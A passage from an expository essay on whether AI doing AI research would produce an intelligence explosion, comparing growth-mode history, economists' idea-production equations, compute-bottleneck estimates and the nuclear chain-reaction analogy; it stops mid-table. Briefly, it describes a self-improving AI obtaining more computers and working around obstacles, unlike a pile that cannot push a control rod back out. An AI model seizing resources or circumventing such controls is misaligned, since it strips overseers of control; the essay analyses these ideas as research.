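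Hanson gave three reasons why machines that could do most human mental work would speed up growth. Factories can make machine workers much faster than families and schools can raise human ones, which he thought could double or quadruple growth rates by itself. The cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, so the cost of a worker would fall at that rate too. And a faster-growing economy would spend more on improving computers. In 1998 he built a formal model of an economy with machine intelligence, which indicated that output might double in a year or so, or even much less, according to his paper on growth modes. The figure of a week to a month comes from the historical pattern, not from that model.

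Hanson's three reasons do not require the machines to become more intelligent than people or to improve themselves. He mostly had in mind emulated human brains, which would be cheap to copy. Economic growth could therefore become extremely fast without the feedback loop that Yudkowsky considered essential.

### Whether the gains would be shared

Hanson also used economic history to argue that no single project would capture most of the gains. He had argued in discussing Engelbart that progress comes from many small improvements. He inferred from this that systems with many parts tend to improve smoothly, and the world economy most smoothly of all. He pointed out that world output grew steadily from 1950 to 2003, with no visible effect from any particular technology.

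The steady growth of world output since 1950 supports the claim that innovations are many and small, but a world total doesn't show who received the gains. The curve would look the same if one country had captured all the growth. Those decades also fall within a single growth mode, while Hanson's forecast is about the very rare innovations that, by his own account, do suddenly change everything.

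In the posts collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson based his evidence about sharing on a comparison of the transitions. The form of life we descend from seems to have wiped out every rival. Success was much less lopsided with farming and industry, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. The trend rests on three cases, and farming fits it loosely. In Hanson's telling, a few hunters settled down to farm, and their communities grew so quickly that they soon made up most of humanity. Some of their neighbors may have copied them, but the farmers could also have become the majority just by outgrowing everyone else.

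A short lead would also matter far more in Hanson's next growth mode than it does now. A group six months ahead of its rivals produces about 2% more than they do if output doubles every 15 years, but 64 times as much if output doubles every month. Gains would spread as they did in the Industrial Revolution only if know-how leaked correspondingly faster. It might, since copying software takes less time than building a mill, but we can't tell from past growth whether it would.

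### A smooth curve instead of steps

Other researchers see one continuous acceleration in the same record. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer built a model on the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast. Kremer also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that for most of history better technology increased the population but left each person about as poor as before. More people then produced more inventions, which allowed the population to grow further.

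In symbols, technology A grows at a rate gp, where p is population and g is each person's research productivity. Output is Apᵅ, with α below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. Output per person, Apᵅ⁻¹, stays at subsistence only if population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Population therefore grows at a rate gp/(1−α). Because this rate rises in proportion to population, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, a pattern called singular, or hyperbolic, growth.

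Kremer's figures roughly fit the model until the 1960s. In the year 1 there were 170 million people, and the population was growing by 0.06% a year. In 1800 there were 900 million, growing by 0.6%, and in 1960 there were 3 billion, growing by 2%. By 1980 there were 4.45 billion, which should have meant growth of almost 3%, but the actual rate was 1.8%. Kremer's explanation was that beyond a certain income, people have fewer children as they get richer, so better technology no longer produces more people.

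He also supported the mechanism by comparing societies that had no contact with one another. Those that started with more people went on to have faster growth in technology and population.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth had been slowing for half a century by that date.

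Roodman applied the idea to world output and allowed for random shocks such as epidemics. In his model, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy raised to a power B, which he estimated at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC. Without shocks, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 15 years, all later doublings together take about 32 years. In Roodman's full model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047.

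Because output cannot become infinite, Roodman treated the result as a sign of instability. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse if growth destroyed something it depends on, such as natural resources. He also noted that Hanson's series of growth modes would lead to a singularity if it continued, because each mode would be much shorter than the last and infinitely many would fit into a finite time.

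Both readings therefore predict growth far faster than today's, but they differ on how much warning there would be. Growth should speed up for decades beforehand if it follows a smooth curve, but it could look normal until a few years before the change if it comes in separate modes. The steady growth since 1950 fits Hanson's separate modes better. His curves also fit the whole record better than a hyperbola, with an average error of 1.8% against 10%, though they have more adjustable parameters and so ought to fit better.

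More recent research is less favorable to both. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages, and that those amounts jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence of the additive pattern across countries and periods. If they are right, the percentage growth rate of productivity will gradually fall unless the amounts added jump again.

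### How much anyone knows about early growth

The dispute over whether growth sped up in steps or along a smooth curve depends heavily on data from before 1500, which are very poor. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel accepted that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but found almost no evidence that this continued a longer trend, and argued that a one-off change explained the data at least as well.

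A small error in the population estimates can erase the earlier acceleration. In Kremer's table, population grew 2.5-fold between the years 1 and 1500. At that rate, it would have grown 450-fold over the previous 10,000 years. The table shows only about 43-fold growth over that period, so growth seems to have sped up. But if there were really 255 million people in the year 1 instead of 170 million, population grew 64-fold over the earlier period, whereas the later rate would have produced only 30-fold growth, so growth slowed down. Christiano, who debated the post with Garfinkel in its comments, agreed that the real error could easily be larger than that.

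Christiano still favored continuous acceleration. He argued that the belief in two sharp revolutions is largely folklore, and that three exponential curves fit "terribly" after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel replied that foraging, farming and industrial societies seem to differ in kind. For example, foragers who keep moving cannot accumulate much capital, and farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals.

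Roodman conceded that growth may well accelerate in episodes, though he objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy (an exponent B of 1), although any B above zero leads to a singularity. But Garfinkel had also run a regression on population up to 1700, and its range for B, from about −0.2 to 0.5, includes zero.

Hanson's first human era has the same weakness. He estimated the hunters' doubling time mostly from the growth in population from about 10,000 people two million years ago to about 4 million when farming began. Those two figures give an average growth rate but cannot show that growth was steady, and in *Testing My Growth Model* he called the data on this era "pretty poor". If the number of hunters stayed flat for most of that time and then rose, there was no steady hunting-era growth rate for farming to increase. The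 Industrial Revolution would then be the only well-documented jump in the series.

### When the inventor changes

Yudkowsky's main objection would apply even if the data were perfect. He compared Hanson's method to extrapolating Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, past the arrival of superhuman AI. Human engineers whose brains all ran at the same speed produced that trend, and progress would surely have been quicker if they had thought a million times faster. Farming, writing and science changed what people knew but left their brains much the same, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would also change the mind doing the inventing.

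Yudkowsky also objected that Hanson predicted the same doubling time whatever the next big innovation was. He could believe that a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points, would cut the economy's doubling time to about seven years. But he thought self-improving AI should have a far larger effect, so Hanson's forecast of one month could not be right for both. He gave no figure for AI because he thought his approach could support only loose conclusions, such as that progress should speed up.

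Hanson answered that his estimate was unconditional. It covered whatever innovation came next, and he had never claimed that every innovation would have the same effect. That is consistent, but it makes the estimate less useful to someone who already assumes that the next innovation is AI and wants a forecast for AI rather than an average over all the possibilities.

Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's theory against the past. If changes to the inventor matter most, the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three jumps look about equally large. Yudkowsky also seemed to credit writing with the rise of farming, which Hanson found implausible because few people could write and their writing did little for agriculture.

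In Hanson's series, the step from animal brains to human hunters comes closest to a change of inventor, since natural selection produced nearly all new designs before it and people produced many of them afterward. Growth sped up about 150-fold, no more than at other steps, but this is not good evidence against Yudkowsky because it compares the size of animal brains with the size of the human economy, which Hanson admitted are not directly comparable. The difference in the pace of invention is far larger. Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

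Kremer's model is less exposed to this objection because it includes a reason for growth to accelerate. More inventors have more ideas, and AI systems that can invent would add to the number of inventors. They could also restore the link between economic growth and the number of inventors, which broke when richer people stopped having more children, because a growing economy can always build more computers. But Kremer's simplest model assumes that all inventors are equally productive and that new ideas do not get harder to find as technology advances. Growth would be faster than the model predicts if AI became better at inventing, and slower if ideas became harder to find.

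## Can economists' equations for research describe AI that does AI research?

The economist Charles Jones dropped Kremer's assumption that ideas stay equally easy to find in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). His model uses an equation called the idea production function:

new ideas per year = constant × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. People who apply this equation to AI treat AI systems as the researchers and assume that AI research works much like other research.

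The exponents are elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1%. λ is the elasticity for researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.5, doubling their number raises the rate by only 41%, because people who work at the same time often duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder technology becomes to improve as it advances. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves technology by the same percentage every year, as in Kremer's model. If β is 0.5, the team's yearly percentage gain falls by 29% each time technology doubles.

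If β is above zero, technology can keep growing at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing too. Along such a path, technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. This ratio, called the returns to research or r, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues found that β is above zero in many industries. They showed that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors took more and more research. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip, for example, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

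However, r can be high even when ideas are getting harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) cites estimates of r of about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics processors, though both may be somewhat too high. An r of 5 means that the cost of computing power halved five times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. Chip research needed a growing workforce, but the added research produced a great deal of progress.

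### Replacing the researchers with AI

Suppose that AI systems can do all the work of AI research and that the number of chips is fixed. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

new ideas per year = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β (that is, if r is above 1) and slows down if β is larger.

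If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones go as follows.

| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | about 70 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 42 months | about 242 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. In the first row, all the doublings after the tenth would together take another 23 months, so efficiency would reach infinity at a finite date, although real software would run into physical limits first.

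A forecaster who knows only r cannot fill in this table. A λ of 1 and a β of 0.8 give an r of 1.25, while a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.3 give an r of 1.67, yet both pairs belong in the first row. The value of r also doesn't determine how long the first doubling takes, which matters as much as whether progress accelerates. Forethought gives examples in which the first doubling takes one month and λ is 1. With an r of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With an r of 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows in the second case, but the software still becomes about 30 times as good in under a year.

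### Is r above 1 for software?

Estimates of r for software are based on research done by humans. The usual method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In image recognition, for instance, the research group Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. It measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

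| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 |

The figure for language models is from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes their range of 1.1 to 3.2 in a comparison. The other figures are from Forethought.

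Most of these estimates are above 1, but some are based on very little evidence. The estimate of 4 for algorithms in general comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Most of those programmers and graduates presumably never tried to improve an algorithm, and Forethought advises particular caution about this figure. The image recognition study measured the cost of training a system, but how many AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of using one after training.

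Forethought then adjusted the estimates by judgment. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and fine-tuning, multiply the gains from better training and might raise r by up to a factor of two. Counting new abilities that efficiency measures miss might raise it by another factor of two. Forethought's best guess after these adjustments was 1 to 4. It lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed number of chips, because the past gains all came while computing power was growing. The final range has 1 in the middle, and the adjustments are about as large as the differences between most of the fields.

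Training time could also slow the loop, since training a leading model can take months. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion but not prevent it, because developers can use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model.

### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

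AI research takes computing power for experiments as well as people to design them. With enough AIs doing research, a company might make up for a shortage of chips by choosing its experiments more carefully. If that didn't work, the AIs would spend their time waiting for chips.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure which is the case. They replaced L with a combination of labor and computing power and estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. σ is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of computing power to staff when computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. If σ is above 1, labor can replace computing power well enough that the condition for an explosion is still λ > β. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology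 advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

One study used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, so labor and computing power looked like good substitutes.

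They got the opposite answer when they counted experiments instead of raw computing power. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the company's best model, it needs more computing power every year. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and they estimated σ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

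The data are too weak to decide between these answers. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used a third as much as training, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs that year. Assuming the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both results would be distorted, especially the second.

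Forethought argues that better software reduces the computing power an experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments. That is true for experiments of a given size. But it doesn't help in Whitfill and Wu's second model, because better software advances the best model just as much, and researchers then need to test their ideas at the new level. A fixed number of chips is therefore less of an obstacle if small experiments can stand in for large ones. They sometimes can, as when OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. This does not show that small experiments would reveal which new designs work best at a large scale.

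### Progress that depended on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to doubt that small experiments are enough. They tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and measured how much computing power each innovation saved. Together, the innovations made the models only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the innovations overlapped.

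Most of the missing progress seemed to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that took more computing power. When they extrapolated this trend to the computing power that a typical notable model used in 2023, the advantage grew to about 350-fold. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text added a factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. Measured in logarithms, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold progress the team could reconstruct. At a small scale, total progress may have been only about 20-fold.

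If this is right, estimates of r attribute to researchers progress that also required more chips, and r would be lower with a fixed number of chips. Even the measured pace of past progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The design's efficiency seems to rise by 63% a year when it is compared with LSTMs, but does not rise at all when it is compared with ordinary Transformers.

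The 350-fold figure is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to training runs thousands of times larger. The team also notes that the LSTM might have scaled better with more thorough tuning. They did not test improvements in training data, and their study stops at 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

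Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress favored large scales but suggest a different reason. Researchers expected to have more computing power every year, so they looked for methods that would work well with more of it. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers, human or AI, would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some academic laboratories already do. If this explanation is right, we can learn little from the record about how fast progress would be with a fixed number of chips, because hardly anyone has been trying to make that kind of progress.

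### Several loops at once

The number of chips will probably not stay fixed, because better AI brings in money that companies can spend on chips. Better AI could also help engineers design better chips. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek analyze such connections in their working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), which treats AI as one part of a network of technologies that help improve one another.

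Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration can sustain it together. Suppose that 1% better software makes software research 0.8% faster and chip research 0.3% faster, while 1% better chips make chip research 0.8% faster and software research 0.3% faster. Progress accelerates only if each 1% improvement speeds up research by more than 1%, so either technology would slow down on its own. But if both improve by 1%, research on each becomes 1.1% faster, and both accelerate. For larger networks, Davidson and his coauthors put all these elasticities in a matrix and check whether its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, is above 1.

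AI progress as a whole could therefore still accelerate if r for software is below 1, but the fastest kind of acceleration is ruled out, since chip factories take years to build and software does not. The economic loops are also harder to measure. According to Cunningham and colleagues, including them takes five more elasticities. One is the effect of better AI on economic output, for which there is little direct evidence. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years.

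### A calibration with current numbers

All of the estimates of r above concern a future in which AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI is already useful enough for progress to keep accelerating without more human researchers or chips. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the returns to research, r;
- the proportional gain in research productivity from a one-point rise in AI capability;
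- the number of points that capability rises when software efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale).

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

They used a value of 1 for r, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. For the third number they used 6.5, based on the historical relationship between a model's score and the computing power used to train it. Acceleration would then sustain itself if the second number were above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point would have to make researchers more than about 15% more productive.

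Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain per point by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough but was getting stronger. With their numbers, the product of the three factors is a little under 0.6. Reaching 1 would have required about a tenfold gain in productivity over those 16 points.

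Each of these inputs is uncertain enough to matter:

The estimate that software efficiency triples each year comes from a study of language model training up to 2023. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for all the techniques used in a modern system. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. If it grew 1.5-fold a year, the threshold would be about 42%.

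**The growth of research effort** should be an average of the growth in staff, experiments and the AI systems that help with research, weighted by each one's share of company spending. Companies don't publish those shares. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If companies already spend a lot on AI coding, total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, and r is lower than 1.

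**The link from efficiency to capability.** The figure of 6.5 measures the effect of using more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better software has the same effect, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the two are not interchangeable.

Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure for the gain in productivity is very likely too high. It also covers only engineering tasks, which are just part of research, and it comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point.

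The average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise in the value of each point. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to be worth more than earlier ones, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. METR's November 2026 finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up, probably mostly because of AI's help, also suggests a rise. The 9% is a reasonable guess at the average since early 2025, but weak evidence about the value of the next point.

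### What economists know only about human researchers

Jones's equation describes one half of the loop, in which research effort improves technology with diminishing returns, and economists have decades of evidence for that half. In the other half, better technology supplies more research effort. Human research has no close equivalent, because better chips or crops do not double the number of scientists. The whole result therefore depends on L being proportional to A, which is an assumption about AI rather than a finding from economics.

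The equation also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that if this were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Economists can ignore the problem when the mix of human talent stays about the same from one decade to the next. It matters more for AI, where the question is whether a million copies of a mediocre researcher can match a few excellent ones.

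Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. In the model, AI progress lets AI do a larger share of the tasks and lets a given number of chips do more work on the tasks AI can already do. An explosion requires both effects. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks people still have to do limit the pace of research. If AI only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and total AI labor doesn't grow.

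Each effect has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency estimate comes from dividing efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year by staff growth of about 2.4-fold a year, and its 95% range is 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli also drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both versions of r were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. The growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined.

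This result is compatible with the finding that the loop is still too weak. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI was helping in 2025 and 2026, when people still did much of the work. Tadepalli considers what would happen if AI kept taking over tasks at the recent pace. If both are right, progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration but could plausibly do so later.

AI labor might also run into diminishing returns sooner than human labor does. METR compared people and AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people's work cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. If that is typical, λ is lower for AI than for people, perhaps because copies of one model tend to think of the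 same ideas. But this was only one task, and the agents' results came from a single run.

Finally, the equation keeps λ and β constant as technology advances. Ord objects to using a power law at all. Cunningham and colleagues expect the elasticities to change, causing temporary "growth spurts". For example, if training a model takes two processes and AI can improve only one of them, progress stalls once the other accounts for nearly all of the cost. Similarly, code that runs at half its maximum speed can only become twice as fast. Forethought agrees that r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed number of chips can do. It sees no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability, since humans were just the first animals clever enough to do science.

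## Do the two analogies describe the same kind of process?

A nuclear chain reaction and AI research done by AI both feed their output back into their input, and both have a threshold at 1, but the thresholds mark different changes. When k rises above 1, the reaction grows exponentially instead of dying away or leveling off. In AI research, there is growth even when r is below 1, and crossing the threshold changes that growth from slowing down to speeding up.

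Let N be the number of neutrons in a pile, T the generation time, and S the number of neutrons that an outside source adds per second. When k is close to 1,

dN/dt = N × (k−1)/T + S

The corresponding equation for AI software on a fixed number of chips, where A is the software's efficiency, is

dA/dt = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

Without an outside source, the neutrons' growth rate is (k−1)/T, however many neutrons the pile holds. The software's growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it changes as the software improves. k determines whether the pile's growth rate is above zero, while r determines whether the software's growth rate rises.

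| Threshold number | Neutrons, with constant k | AI software, with constant λ and β |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Die away, or level off if there is an outside source | Keeps improving, by a smaller percentage each year |
| Exactly 1 | Stay constant, or rise by equal amounts if there is an outside source | Grows exponentially |
| Above 1 | Grow exponentially | Accelerates, and would reach infinity at a finite date |

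Cunningham and colleagues describe exponential growth in the economic model as a knife edge, because it requires feedback of exactly the right strength. In a nuclear pile, any constant k above 1 produces exponential growth.

When r is above 1, the economic model is therefore more explosive than the nuclear one, in the sense that software's doubling time shrinks. A bomb multiplies its neutrons far faster than any laboratory improves its software, but with a constant k their doubling time stays the same and their number is finite at every moment.

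Below the threshold, the economic model also allows more growth than the nuclear one. If λ − β is −0.2, efficiency eventually grows as the fifth power of time, so a tenfold increase in elapsed time raises efficiency by a factor of about 100,000. The percentage growth rate keeps falling, but efficiency has no ceiling.

### What a subcritical loop would look like

A subcritical pile with an outside source of neutrons resembles human research assisted by AI. Suppose people make 10 improvements to AI every six months, and each improvement enables AI to find half an improvement, on average, in the next six months. The six-month total rises from 10 to 15, then 17.5, and levels off at 20.

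The number of improvements per round levels off, but the AI keeps getting better, twice as fast as people could have improved it alone. By the 1/(1−k) formula, a k of 0.99 would make progress a hundred times as fast as human research. Progress would still depend on people, because if they stopped working, each round would bring fewer improvements than the last.

A subcritical loop could therefore transform the world. Ord points out that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress, along with many of the dangers people associate with an explosion. A subcritical loop could also look like an explosion for some time. If k were 0.9 and each round took six months, the number of improvements per round would rise from 10 to about 65 in five years and keep climbing toward 100.

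This picture assumes that improvements do not get harder to find. If they do get harder, people contribute less each round and k falls, so a realistic model has to include this growing difficulty.

### Yudkowsky's returns on cognitive reinvestment

Five years after the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the question in economic terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked what returns an AI would get from "cognitive reinvestment", in which it would use its abilities to obtain more computing power, faster processors or better algorithms, which would then increase those abilities. He put the question more simply in *New report*, a post announcing the paper: "does this process die out or blow up?"

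The paper retells the story of the Chicago pile and defines k, but a footnote says that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that "no argument by analogy is intended". Yudkowsky used k as a label for three positions:

- **k well below 1, an "intelligence fizzle".** Each further gain in ability takes exponentially more work. People can build AIs as clever as the best scientists, but they cost more than they are worth.
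- **k slightly above 1, an "intelligence combustion".** AIs join a world economy that already grows exponentially, and its growth rate rises gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Prompt k far above 1, an "intelligence explosion".** An AI rewrites its own software or gets hold of more computers, and reinvests the gains without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

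The second position shows how the two thresholds can be confused. Yudkowsky took the economy's steady exponential growth as a sign that its k is slightly above 1. That inference would be right for a nuclear pile. But in the economists' equation, steady growth can come from a research workforce that keeps expanding while ideas get harder to find, so we can't infer from it what would happen if AI supplied the researchers. The list also leaves out loops with k just below 1, which could speed up research many times over without sustaining themselves.

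Yudkowsky gave a good reason for treating the problem as economics. A rational agent looks for ways around obstacles. An AI short of chips, for example, could look for algorithms that need fewer of them. A nuclear pile doesn't respond this way. If someone pushes a cadmium rod into it, the bricks do not push the rod back out or rearrange themselves so that it absorbs fewer neutrons.

An AI would also choose the investments that pay off fastest. Yudkowsky compared an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 0.1% in an hour. If the gains from the second can be reinvested every hour at the same rate, they compound to about 6,300-fold in a year. He therefore expected an AI to improve its code before building chip factories, at least until it ran out of improvements to make to its code.

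Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns would be high came from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each gain in intelligence were much harder than the last. Brains also grew about fourfold while their wiring improved. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, he argued, better wiring would have led to smaller brains that did the same work using less energy.

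He concluded that natural selection had linear or slightly better than linear returns on its cumulative effort. If an intelligent system did this work instead, each gain would speed up the next. He predicted "bottleneck or breakthrough", meaning that a self-improving AI would either get stuck without outside help or take off, with only a narrow range of cases in between.

That prediction depends on whether intelligence grows linearly with cumulative effort or faster. If growth is linear, and an AI's effort per year is proportional to its intelligence, the result is ordinary exponential growth, closer to combustion than explosion. If intelligence grows as effort to the power 1.1, it reaches infinity at a finite date. If it grows as the square root of effort, the AI gains the same amount every year. We cannot tell from fossils whether the exponent is 1 or 1.1, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that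 the returns were hard to quantify. He also thought that selection for intelligence had probably grown stronger over time, which would mean that equal periods do not represent equal effort.

The paper ends with an open problem. Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its own curve for returns on reinvestment, so that others could check it against history.

### A reproduction number for AI research

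The mathematics of a chain reaction applies more directly in a model by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research:

R = χa/σ

Here a measures how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later AI research. χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment. σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder as AI improves. Suppose a 1% improvement could make research 0.9% more productive, but only two-thirds of that gain reaches the next system, so the realized gain is 0.6%. If the same improvement makes further progress 0.4% harder, R is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

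Neutrons reproduce in a pile, but the thing that reproduces in Burtsev's model is a small lead over the course that progress would otherwise have taken. If a laboratory makes a lucky discovery and moves slightly ahead of schedule, it faces harder problems, which slow it down, but it also gets better AI to help, which speeds it up. The lead grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1, even though the laboratory makes progress in both cases.

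This connects the two thresholds. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so χa plays the same role as λ in the economists' equation, σ plays the same role as β, and R is the same ratio as r. Suppose a laboratory has a 1% lead in efficiency and there is no delay in the feedback. By the time efficiency has risen a thousandfold, the lead grows to about 4% if λ − β is 0.2, or shrinks to about 0.25% if λ − β is −0.2. The economic threshold is therefore a kind of k = 1 that applies to leads in capability instead of capability itself.

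Burtsev finds that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for being above the threshold of R = 1. Money, chips and human effort can drive fast progress even if R is well below 1. A loop with R just above 1 amplifies leads so slowly at first that it is hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. To find out which side of the threshold AI research is on, researchers would have to measure the feedback and the growing difficulty separately, over several generations of AI.

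R does not depend on the speed of research, because faster research reaches both the better AI and the harder problems sooner. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's suggestion in 2008 that more computers could push an AI over the threshold, as adding uranium does to a nuclear pile. In Burtsev's simplest model, more computers only make everything happen sooner. He allows that they could also change R, for instance if extra experiments helped more AI discoveries survive testing.

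To illustrate the model, Burtsev placed broadly competent AI halfway to the limit of current methods and far stronger AI 80% of the way there. Without feedback, reaching the first level takes 24 years, a figure loosely based on surveys of experts. The runs differ only in the strength of the feedback.

| Highest value of R | Years to broadly competent AI | Years to far stronger AI | Years between them |
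|---|---|---|---|
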